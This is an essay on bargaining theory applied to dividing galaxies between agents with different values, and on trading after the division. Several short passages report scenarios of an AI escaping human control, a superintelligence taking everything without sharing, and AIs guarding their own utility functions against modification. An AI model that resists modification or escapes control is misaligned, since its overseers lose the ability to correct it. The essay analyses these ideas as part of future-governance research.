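# Dividing resources between agents with different values, trading afterwards, and reasons to change one's own preferences

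## What a bargain between agents with different values involves

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies agents who could all gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms, such as a union and an employer or a buyer and a seller. Sometimes the agents have different values and disagree about what the resources are for, not just about price, so whatever serves one side's purposes is lost to the other's. What should such agents agree to? Since the terms depend on what each of them wants, could either get a better deal by wanting something else?

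The resources at stake may be very large. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines factions competing for the whole future light cone, or every region of space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. He argues that such factions would usually do better to compromise than to fight for all of it.

### Ada, Ben and 100 galaxies

Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, have 100 identical galaxies between them. Ada wants galaxies used for one purpose and Ben wants them used for another, and each galaxy can serve only one purpose. Ada and Ben could be people, states, political movements or AI systems, as long as each has preferences and acts on them.

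A utility function describes in numbers how much an agent values each outcome, including risky ones. Suppose Ada's utility is the number of galaxies she gets. A fair coin toss for 100 galaxies or none is then worth the average of 100 and 0, which is 50, so she is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 50 galaxies. Ada has linear values, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much to her, without limit.

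Ben has diminishing values, meaning each additional unit of resources is worth less to him than the one before. If his utility is the square root of the number of galaxies he gets, 25 galaxies are worth 5 to him and all 100 are worth only 10. The coin toss for everything is then worth 5, so he would swap it for a guaranteed 25 galaxies. Economists call Ben risk-averse and Ada risk-neutral. Tomasik's example of someone like Ben is an egoist who mainly wants one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten for backup, and has much less use for the rest of the cosmos.

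The disagreement point is what each side gets if no bargain is reached. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that either party can bring about this outcome alone by refusing to agree, while every other outcome needs both parties. So neither will accept a bargain that gives them less than they would get without one. In the simplest case, Ada and Ben can't reach the galaxies without cooperating, so both get nothing if they don't agree. Ada might instead already hold 20 of the galaxies, or the alternative to a bargain might be a war.

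Tomasik is interested in the case where the disagreement point is war. If Ada and Ben each have an even chance of winning all 100 galaxies, and fighting destroys nothing either of them values, Ada values the war as highly as 50 galaxies for certain, and Ben values it as highly as 25. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful division with 60 for Ada and 40 for Ben. This division is a Pareto improvement over war, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. The gains from trade are the improvement over the disagreement point that a bargain makes possible, judged by each side's own values. Here they exist only because Ben dislikes risk. If his values were linear like Ada's, he would also need at least 50 galaxies to agree, and no division could leave both sides better off than the war. Tomasik makes the same point about linear agents whose aims exclude each other completely.

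Any division that gives Ada between 50 and 75 galaxies is at least as good as war for both of them. Within that range, every galaxy Ada gains is one that Ben loses, so they still have to settle who gets what.

### Nash's solution

For a long time economists thought the matter ended there. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, recalls that Edgeworth and Hicks, among others, had judged two-party bargains of this kind to be indeterminate. The mathematician John Nash disagreed. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a definite answer, now known as the Nash bargaining solution: the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. In symbols, Ada and Ben should

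maximise (uA − dA)(uB − dB),

where uA and uB are their utilities under the agreement and dA and dB are their utilities at the disagreement point. Only agreements that leave neither side below the disagreement point count.

In the simplest case, both agents have linear values and get nothing if they fail to agree, so dA and dB are zero. If Ada gets x galaxies, Ben gets 100 − x, and the product is x(100 − x). A 60–40 division gives a product of 2,400, and an equal division gives 2,500. This is the maximum, because moving k galaxies from one side to the other changes the product to (50 + k)(50 − k), which is 2,500 − k². Ada and Ben therefore get 50 galaxies each.

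The product looks arbitrary, but Nash did not start from it. He started from conditions that he thought a reasonable bargain should meet:

- No other available agreement is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- The result does not depend on the units in which anyone measures utility.
- If some agreements that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

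He then proved that maximising the product is the only rule that meets them all. The first two are enough in the easy case, because Ada and Ben are in identical positions and should not waste any galaxies. The other two extend the answer to cases where their positions differ. They are also more open to dispute, and rival rules that drop one of them divide the galaxies differently.

The same formula with other values and other disagreement points gives these divisions:

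| Ada's values | Ben's values | If they fail to agree | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | linear | both get nothing | 50 | 50 |
| linear | square root | both get nothing | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| square root | square root | both get nothing | 50 | 50 |
| linear | linear | Ada keeps 20, Ben gets nothing | 60 | 40 |
| linear | square root | even-odds war for all 100 | 63.1 | 36.9 |

In the second row, Ben's diminishing values reduce his share by a third. If one galaxy moves from Ben to Ada, starting from a 50–50 split, her utility rises by 2 per cent while his falls by only about 1 per cent, so the product of their utilities rises. It keeps rising with further transfers until Ada has twice as much as Ben. Kıbrıs works through the same numbers for a country negotiating a tariff rate with the European Union, and cites the more general result that, under Nash's rule, an agent does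 better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

By contrast, Ada gains nothing by caring *more*. Suppose she insists that every galaxy is worth twice as much to her as the first row assumes. Her utility doubles for every possible division, so the product doubles too, and the maximum stays at 50–50. Nash uses utilities to represent an agent's choices among outcomes and gambles, and doubling all of them represents the same choices. To gain by changing its preferences, an agent therefore has to change more than their scale, for instance how fast the value of extra galaxies falls off.

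### What the terms depend on

In Nash's model, the result depends only on which agreements are possible, the two sides' preferences and the disagreement point. Two physically different negotiations count as the same problem if they offer the same combinations of utility and have the same disagreement point. Who discovered the galaxies, whose purpose is nobler and who speaks first do not matter unless they change somebody's utilities or what happens when talks fail. This feature is called welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that some critics object to it.

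Bargaining skill plays no part in Nash's theory either. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe this as his break with tradition, since even von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had left the outcome to psychological factors outside their model. Nash excluded skill by assuming that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. In another model that Binmore and colleagues analyse, the parties take turns making offers while delay reduces the value of a deal. The more patient side gets more in that model, but patience is itself a preference.

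Nash's first model also assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Real bargainers often can, and they can also make commitments, which bind them to later actions they might otherwise not want to take. The economist Thomas Schelling, who built a theory of bargaining around commitment, argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If Ada can make it visibly impossible for herself to accept fewer than 70 galaxies, and Ben gets nothing without a deal, then Ben's best move is to take the remaining 30. But Ben may make the same commitment at the same moment, in which case their demands add up to 140 galaxies and both get nothing.

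A threat is a conditional commitment to make things worse for another agent unless it concedes something. Ben might rig his own equipment to wreck ten of the galaxies Ada already holds unless she signs. Schelling points out that someone who makes this kind of threat has no reason to carry it out, either before the other side refuses or after. Ben only wants the threat to make Ada sign, so unless something binds him, she can refuse and expect him not to follow through. Binmore and colleagues share Schelling's doubts about how often bargainers can bind themselves. They assume that a rational opponent will dismiss a "final offer" as empty talk unless the speaker would gain by standing firm.

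### Lying, changing and sending someone else

Commitments and threats leave an agent's preferences unchanged. An agent can also try to change the preferences that enter the bargain, in several ways that are easy to confuse. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he would pay no more than $16,000. The buyer can lie. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he can instead make the claim true by moving the business. The seller will then believe him, with good reason, but Schelling observes that the buyer ends up no better off than if he had paid the higher price. The buyer can also buy through an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

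Ben has the same options. In the case shown in the table's second row, honest bargaining gets him 33.3 galaxies, worth about 5.8 to him.

Misreporting means stating preferences one does not have while keeping one's real ones. If Ben says his values are linear and Ada believes him, the formula gives him 50 galaxies, worth about 7.1 by his real values. He can then use them however he likes. This works only as long as Ada cannot check his claim.

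Preference change means really altering what one wants, so that later choices follow the new values. If Ben makes his values linear, he also gets 50 galaxies, however closely Ada inspects him. But he might then be offered a venture that turns his 50 galaxies into 100 with a probability of 51 per cent and otherwise loses them all. With linear values he accepts, because the expected 51 galaxies are more than 50. By his original values, which he had to use when deciding whether to change, the venture is worth only 5.1, less than he would have had from bargaining honestly and keeping those values. Whether the change benefits him by his original values therefore depends on the choices he will face afterwards, as well as on the share it wins him.

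A delegate is an agent appointed to bargain for someone else, and the delegate's preferences may differ from that person's. If Ben sends a delegate with linear values and Ada has to bargain with the delegate, the result is again 50 galaxies. If the delegate's job ends there, Ben receives the galaxies with his own preferences unchanged. If the delegate also stays on to run them, the problem with the risky venture returns. Schelling saw this device in car insurance. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident.

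### How the subject developed

These ideas come from several literatures that developed largely separately. Nash published his solution in 1950 and extended it to bargaining with threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Serrano recounts that Nash saw this required "a sort of umpire" to hold the players to their threats and bargains. Schelling had the idea of commitment as a graduate student, while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he then saw it confirmed repeatedly in foreign-aid and military negotiations. His 1956 essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which applied the idea to nuclear deterrence. In the late 1970s economists began to ask what happens to Nash's solution when the bargainers choose which utility functions to report. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive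 Compatibility*, traces the method to work by Kurz on a taxation game. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, applied it to the division of a single good, and Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, to the division of several. The agents in all of that work misreport their preferences but do not change them. Research on artificial intelligence brought in agents that might rewrite their own goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, but that some exceptional ones would want to modify theirs.

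## Dividing the resources: proposed rules and the behaviour each rewards

Ada and Ben can't trade until each of them owns something, and nobody owns any galaxies yet. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, space is the "province of all mankind", so every state may explore and use it, but none may appropriate it. Wood (2026), in *Two commons, one pattern*, compares this with the seventeenth-century doctrine that the sea was too vast for anyone to own. He observes that, in practice, places that belong to everyone tend to go to whoever arrives first with the means to use them.

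First come, first served will apply if nobody agrees on another rule, and it rewards speed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes the likely race, in which each party uses resources to launch more probes and push them closer to the speed of light. Nobody knows how much this would waste, since it depends on how quickly a coloniser could harvest most of a star's energy. In the worst case, according to Forethought, the race would use up much of the resources' value and favour "locust" values, which aim only at acquiring and consuming more. An agent that wants galaxies for anything else would fall behind whenever it stopped to use some of them.

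Parties might find it easier to agree on a different rule before they know who would win the race. *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that take effect only when a certain condition is met, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

### Counting people or counting wealth

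The simplest rule is to give everyone an equal share. *If the stars were given out today* uses an estimate of 20 billion galaxies that life from Earth could ever affect, with about 100 billion stars in each. Each of 8 billion people would get 2.5 galaxies.

The essay divides the stars in proportion to current wealth. It puts world wealth at $450 trillion, so each dollar entitles its owner to about 4.4 million stars, and $22,500 to a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. If people only ever settle the Milky Way, a person needs $4,500 of wealth to receive one star.

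| Net worth | Share of people | Average per person, all reachable galaxies | Average per person, Milky Way only |
|---|---|---|---|
| under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.03 galaxies | 0.16 stars |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.74 galaxies | 3.7 stars |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 galaxies | 30 stars |
| over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 galaxies | 400 stars |
| *equal shares, for comparison* | 100% | 2.5 galaxies | 12.5 stars |

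The 26 people worth more than $50 billion would get around 5 million galaxies each. Most people have less than the world's average wealth, about $56,000, and would do better with an equal share. Still, even someone in the poorest group would get about 3 billion stars, or 0.03 galaxies, and the essay concludes that it is hard to imagine anyone's appetite going unsatisfied. That is true of people with diminishing values, but someone with linear values would care very much about getting 0.03 galaxies rather than 5 million.

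Giving each person an equal share rewards making more people. If Ben makes nine copies of himself before the count, he and his copies get ten of the eleven shares, or 90.9 galaxies, and Ada gets 9.1. If Ben is a computer program, making the copies may take almost no resources. The parties could count only people who were alive on some past date, but then nobody born later gets a share. They could also treat all copies of one person as a single claimant, but Ben could get around that by raising many children to share his aims, perhaps secretly. It is hard to see how a government could stop him without interfering in how everybody raises their children.

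Dividing resources according to wealth rewards people for being as rich as possible on the day wealth is measured. Until then, they have reason to take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose any safety measure that might delay their profits. Ada, whose values are linear, would accept a coin toss that either triples her fortune or wipes it out, because it raises her expected number of galaxies by half. If she bets on a dangerous technology, other people bear much of the risk.

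Dividing resources by headcount or by wealth doesn't reward anyone for having particular preferences. Ben's diminishing values reduce his share by a third under Nash's solution, but they don't affect it under either of these rules, so he has no reason to hide or change them. A patient person may have saved more by the time wealth is counted, but the wealth rule would give the same number of galaxies to an impatient person who had inherited the same amount.

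Resources may also end up divided by wealth without anybody proposing it. Scott Alexander's essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that governments now have to serve their citizens partly because they need their labour. Cheap AI labour removes much of that pressure, so there may be less redistribution in future than there is now, and a few immortal trillionaires might end up controlling most of the cosmos. But people usually defend inequality on the grounds that it rewards work and talent, and many oppose redistribution because they hope to be rich one day. Both reasons would lose their force in an economy that no longer needed human work, so voters might favour redistribution more than they do now.

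### Dividing by power

A third rule gives each side a share that matches its chance of winning a conflict. The argument for this is that nobody then has a reason to overturn the division by force. Suppose Ada has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war against Ben, and both have linear values. If the war would destroy nothing, she expects 70 galaxies from fighting and will reject an equal division. She will accept one only if the war would destroy at least 29 of the 100 galaxies, because 70 per cent of the rest is then less than 50.

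Nash's solution depends on both the odds and the destruction. If the war would destroy 20 galaxies, Ada can expect 56 from it and Ben 24. Peace saves the other 20, which they share equally, so Ada gets 66 and Ben gets 34. The more destructive the war would be, the closer the split is to equal.

The trouble with this rule is what it encourages beforehand. Say that each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on weapons, and that both count the cost in galaxies. If Ada spends a and Ben spends b, her expected result is

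100a/(a + b) − a.

When Ben spends 25, this is highest if Ada also spends 25, and vice versa. Their odds are then equal, as they would be if neither had armed, but together they have spent the equivalent of 50 galaxies. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a state might behave in such a contest. The state would treat economic strength on Earth mainly as a way to gain an advantage in space. It might invest so heavily in space manufacturing that rivals would consider matching it too damaging to their own economy and security, or it might build up slowly and stealthily from its existing space assets.

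Preferences do not matter here either if the parties divide the resources strictly by their odds of winning, but they matter a good deal if the parties bargain under the threat of war. For example, Ben's dislike of risk makes him settle for less.

### The plan in AI 2040

The most detailed recent proposal for dividing the cosmos comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and nobody builds it until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. An epilogue and a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, cover the division of space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that discussing which type of auction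 should decide who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

The plan combines several of the rules. It distributes claims to space resources broadly and lets people trade them, including for assets on Earth. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it describes this as somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses releasing the resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. The epilogue describes a plan that would set aside 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically. Under any division, universal rights, including bans on torture and slavery, would limit what owners may do with their share. According to the supplement, these rights are hard to define because it is not obvious what counts as a negative experience, and advanced AI may have to work out the exact limits.

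The supplement rejects dividing resources by bargaining power because, as the arms race suggests, people who expect such a division will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks. Yet the epilogue accepts that the wealthy will end up controlling much of space, because they can buy other people's claims. Critics reply that this recreates the problem, since people still have a strong reason to grab money now if it will buy galaxies later.

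### Should people be able to sell their share?

Under an equal division, each person would receive 2.5 galaxies. At $22,500 per galaxy, that share would be worth about $56,000, which is over five times what anyone in the poorest group owns today. Many people would probably sell. Something like this happened in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the government gave ordinary citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy.

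The comparison is imperfect, since Russians sold partly because they needed the money and nobody in AI 2040 is poor. Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2035 each American in that world receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year. People there would sell a galaxy because they'd rather have something else. But they might still misjudge what they were selling, and their descendants would have to live with the result.

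They would lose very little if people mainly want houses and other luxuries, since the value of extra floor space falls off quickly. But resources can also lengthen lives. A galaxy holds a limited supply of usable energy, and a mind needs energy to run, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The case against permanent inequality is therefore much stronger if people have linear values about years of life. If their values are diminishing, the owner of a single galaxy has nearly everything he could want, and he may have sold his other one and a half for a good price.

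One way to prevent concentration is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them out for a thousand years. Most countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. Inalienable shares also reduce the incentive to accumulate money before the division, because nobody can use it to buy anyone else's share.

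A strict ban on trading galaxies would block trades that both sides want. Suppose Ada and Ben each hold 50 galaxies, and some of Ben's suit Ada's purpose much better than his own. Both would gain from an exchange, but the ban would forbid it. A milder rule could forbid selling galaxies for assets on Earth but let people swap one galaxy for another and make agreements about how to use the galaxies they keep. This distinction would be hard to enforce, though, because a clever lawyer can make a sale look like an agreement about use.

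If buyers in a free market pay too little, a government a thousand years later may declare the sales unfair and reverse them. Someone who wants to keep a galaxy for billions of years therefore has some reason to pay a price that later generations will regard as fair.

### Releasing the resources in stages

Another way to avoid a permanent mistake is to leave most of the resources undivided. The supplement's stages would spread the division over time, but they could be based on distance instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each shell beyond that, also 1,000 light years thick, to some future competition or civic process. This would hold back almost everything, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If stars were evenly spread, the second 1,000 light years would contain 7 times as many as the first, the third 19 times as many and the tenth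 271 times as many.

A reader's comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests going more slowly still. Everyone's resources would first grow tenfold, and people would review what went wrong before allowing the next tenfold increase. The commenter estimates that about seven more steps would bring each person to a full share of the Sun's energy output, before anyone had left for another star.

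Allocating resources in stages weakens the incentive to grab everything before a single deadline. If wealth is very unequal when AI arrives, that inequality fixes only the first allocation. But each later round gives people something new to compete for. Those who did well in the first round could use their resources to enhance themselves and win the next one, unless the rules compensate for their head start. If a later round goes to whoever controls the civic process, the parties will compete to control it. Someone also has to keep the unallocated shells empty until then, for instance by sending an AI guardian with every probe.

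Staging does not by itself reward particular preferences, but preferences can matter once the parties start trading. A person who cares little about anything more than a century away would sell a claim on the later shells for almost nothing. Patient people would buy these claims and could end up with most of the universe, whether the first rounds divide resources per person or by wealth.

### Rewarding altruism, and equalising satisfaction

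Setting aside a share for altruists may remedy the scramble by rewarding people who help others in the years before the division, but it's hard to tell who has been altruistic. Suppose Ada and Ben reserve 10 of their 100 galaxies for whichever of them has done more good. If Ben can win the prize with public gestures that are as bad for him as losing two galaxies, he comes out eight ahead, and he'll choose the gestures that impress the judges whether or not they help anyone. Any fixed measure of altruism gives people a reason to do this. Announcing the prize only after the behaviour it rewards might help, but anyone who has read the proposal already knows that the prize may come.

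The reward for being good is also fairly small, because 90 per cent of the galaxies go elsewhere. A person who fears permanent poverty will probably do better by earning money than by being good and hoping for a share.

Unlike the rules based on the number of agents or on money, this rule comes close to rewarding a preference itself. An agent that really cares about others does not have to work out each time whether a good deed will be noticed, and judges who can inspect its motives will find that it cares. The surest way to qualify may therefore be to become altruistic. Whether this change serves the agent's original values depends on how much it then gives away.

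Shares depend most directly on preferences when the aim is to make everyone equally satisfied. Resources matter because of what they do for people, and a person with a serious disability may need more of them to live equally well, which an equal split per person ignores. But to equalise satisfaction, the parties have to measure it, and the result then depends on what each of them wants.

Suppose Ada and Ben score satisfaction from 0, for no galaxies, to 1, for all 100. With 50 galaxies each, Ada's linear values give her a score of 0.5, while Ben's square-root values give him 0.71. Equalising their scores takes 61.8 galaxies for Ada and 38.2 for Ben, which puts both at 0.618. Ben gets fewer galaxies because he is easier to please. If he were harder to please, with satisfaction that rose with the *square* of his share, the same rule would give him 61.8 galaxies and Ada 38.2. Philosophers call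 such preferences expensive tastes, and a rule that equalises satisfaction rewards people for acquiring them or pretending to have them.

### Would any division hold?

All of these rules assume that people will still respect property after superintelligence arrives. Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks it naive to expect that people will one day exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and attributes the idea to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". *Dos Capital* asks why property rights should hold indefinitely at the scale of galaxies when they are not secure over the long term even on Earth. It adds that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will invest it better than people do and end up with all of it. Humans could then lose their share even if everyone followed the rules.

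People might also take resources from each other. In the discussion of Lermen's essay, a commenter argues that the head of a leading AI company could fill the key positions with loyal staff, much as Stalin did in the Soviet Union. In the commenter's view, such a person would gain far more from ruling everything within reach than from being a trillionaire, and would need to buy off only a few others. Shareholders would then own galaxies on paper, but no court could enforce their claims.

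The AI Futures Project worries about the same outcome and designed Plan A to prevent it. In AI 2040, dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so no company has the only superintelligence. Once people are confident that the AI systems are trustworthy, the systems take control of the most dangerous weapons and refuse to take part in a coup, while human governments continue to make policy. The plan answers the commenter's objection only if its earlier steps succeed, so someone who buys AI shares today as a stake in the galaxies is betting on those steps as well as on the company.

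The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib give a more general reply in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They defend market economies under democratic government as the best approach to the far future, even with transformative AI and space colonisation. They argue that writers who expect small errors to cause permanent catastrophe underestimate how much institutions have helped liberal societies avoid predicted crises. That record is good evidence that property can survive large economic changes, but weaker evidence about a world with one overwhelmingly powerful agent, because no one in past liberal societies was strong enough to do without everybody else.

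Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes up that case in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). Some people had hoped that a superintelligence with no concern for humans would still leave them a few galaxies, because it would follow a decision theory that recommends cooperation. The hope comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent following such a theory will cooperate if it knows its opponent reasons exactly as it does, because their choices will match.

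Soares replies that such an agent cooperates only when the other side's behaviour depends on its choice, and betrays an opponent who will cooperate anyway. For humans to benefit, they would have to tell in advance which AI systems would later share, and build only those. If they can't, an AI gains nothing by sharing. Nash's formula gives the same result. If Ada can take all 100 galaxies without Ben's consent and he has nothing to offer her, her disagreement point is 100, no agreement improves on it, and Ben gets nothing.

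One reply is that the AI might care about humans a little. Suppose its utility is its own share of the universe plus a billionth of the logarithm of the humans' share. It then does best by giving humans a billionth of everything, which is 20 galaxies. But this depends on what the AI values, so it doesn't contradict Soares, who claims only that decision theory can't make an AI care about humans if it doesn't already.

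Another reply is to bargain earlier, while humans still have something to offer. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan in which humans, in the years before superintelligence, would be ready to trade with any AI that escaped their control rather than treat it purely as an enemy. An AI with a poor chance of seizing everything might accept a guaranteed share, just as Ben prefers 40 galaxies to an even chance of all 100. The humans would still need some assurance that the AI would keep the bargain once it was strong enough to break it.

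## Trading after the division: where the gains come from

People usually trade because they own, like or need different things, but they can also trade because they disagree about what is right. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient, but he gives 10 per cent of his income to help poor people abroad. Neither changes the other's mind, but they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. In return for a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars more a year for a cause he cares about, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at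 a modest cost.

People who want opposite things can trade too, provided they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The charities are campaigning on opposite sides of the same bill, so the donations would roughly cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. They don't need to agree about how effective the two campaigns are. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each values the original pair of donations the same as a single $500 donation to their own side. Each should still prefer the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

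A few such trades have happened. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair helped people in different states swap votes. In 2000, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader, who needed 5 per cent of the vote to qualify for federal funding. A site called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donations in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably for legal reasons.

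Many more people might be willing to make deals like Rebecca and Christopher's. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and found large majorities open to such deals. They were more willing to trade over party politics than over reproductive rights. People with strong views were less willing, and their main worry was whether the other side would be honest. The survey is weak evidence about how many people would actually trade, because respondents didn't have to give anything up when they said yes.

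Pelc also points out a difference from ordinary trade. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that other people prefer raspberries, because that leaves more blueberries to trade for. But Victoria would rather Paul agreed with her about animals, and she trades with him only because he doesn't.

She also gains nothing if Paul would have stopped eating meat anyway. Ord calls her confidence that he wouldn't have stopped "counterfactual trust", and considers the lack of it a big obstacle to moral trade. A contract can't provide this trust, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done. The problem is rare in ordinary shopping, because nobody expects shops to give their goods away.

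### Giving up what matters least

Tomasik applies the same idea to a contest for control of the future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each camp has an even chance of building the first artificial general intelligence and imposing its values on everything. If winning is worth 100 to either camp and losing 0, each has an expected value of 50.

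Tomasik's compromise eliminates 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, but only those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. It keeps some copies of everything for diversity, and adds robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. If this outcome is worth 60 per cent as much to the ecologists as victory, each camp is certain of 60 per cent of the value of victory, instead of an expected 50 per cent.

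The numbers are invented, and some ecologists would refuse the compromise. Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to have real predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". Both camps can gain even if one is stronger. In a variant where the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, Tomasik assumes a particular range of possible compromises and finds that Nash's solution gives the ecologists about 88 instead of 80, and the welfarists about 34 instead of 20.

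### Different places, materials and times

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe several differences between groups that would still allow trade in a very advanced society. For example, some groups may care more about places close to home.

Suppose 10 of the 100 galaxies are near and 90 are far away. Ada values every galaxy at 1. Ben values the near ones at 9 each and the far ones at 1/9 each, so the whole set is worth 100 to either of them. If they split each kind equally, each gets 5 near galaxies and 45 far ones. That share is worth 50 to Ada and 45 + 5 = 50 to Ben. If Ben takes all the near galaxies and Ada takes all the far ones, Ada's share is worth 90 to her and Ben's is worth 10 × 9 = 90 to him.

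They gain because they disagree about what a near galaxy is worth compared with a far one. Neither has diminishing values here, since Ben's tenth near galaxy is worth as much to him as his first. If they disagreed less, they'd gain less. For example, if near galaxies were worth 2 to Ben and far ones 8/9, the best exchange that benefits both equally would raise each of them only from 50 to about 53.

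They also have to agree on an exchange rate. In the original example, Ada gives up 5 near galaxies for 45 far ones, or nine far galaxies for each near one. But she would accept any rate above one, and Ben would give up to 81.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a more lopsided trade. Most people get an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, gets every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would then have a future close to the best they could imagine. A minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could likewise trade with a majority that hardly cares to get those minds better treatment, as long as the improvement takes few resources.

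Agents may also need different materials. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make paperclips, sharing the cosmos with agents who want to run simulations of flourishing lives. The paperclip maximiser needs planets with iron and carbon to make steel, while the other agents need stars for energy. They can therefore swap planets for stars even if both have linear values.

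Differences in patience are another reason to trade. Some people will want resources soon, perhaps to help those now alive, while others won't mind waiting. Suppose each galaxy yields one unit of energy now and another in a later age, and Ada and Ben have 50 galaxies each. Ada values both units equally, but Ben values a later unit at a tenth of an early one. Before trading, Ada's energy is worth 100 to her, and Ben's is worth 55 to him. If Ben gives Ada all 50 of his later units for 25 of her early ones, her total rises to 125 and his to 75. Ben receives his units first, so Ada needs some way to make sure he delivers hers later.

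### Attitudes to risk

Even a very advanced society may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy until its probes get there. Suppose Ben has the square-root values he started with and owns only a claim to 50 distant galaxies, with an even chance that aliens already occupy them all. The claim is worth as much to him as 12.5 galaxies for certain. Ada has linear values, so she values it at 25. Both benefit if she gives him between 12.5 and 25 certain galaxies for the claim. Ada in effect insures Ben, taking on his risk in return for more galaxies on average.

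Two sides can also gain if they dislike risk equally. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, while the loser gets 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so their utility is the logarithm of their resources. The gamble is then worth only as much to each side as 100 units for certain, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Both sides still prefer the split unless one side's chance of winning is above roughly 92 per cent.

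Such a deal has to come before anyone knows who will win, just as people have to insure a house before it burns down. The uncertainty can even be philosophical. A person who cares about doing good only if there are objective moral facts could agree to receive resources if AI systems conclude that there are, and to give some up if they conclude there aren't. But people who make these deals early may bind themselves to enormous commitments they don't yet understand. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can stake and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

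Some agents may prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share of the resources. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To such an agent, 50 of 100 galaxies are worth 2,500 and an even chance of getting all 100 is worth 5,000, so it would prefer the gamble to any guaranteed share below about 71 galaxies. No division could satisfy two agents like this, but they could agree to toss a coin for everything, which would spare them the losses of a war. Ord also proposes a coin toss for two people who would achieve more by working together but can't agree on whose project to work on.

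### Using the same galaxy for both purposes

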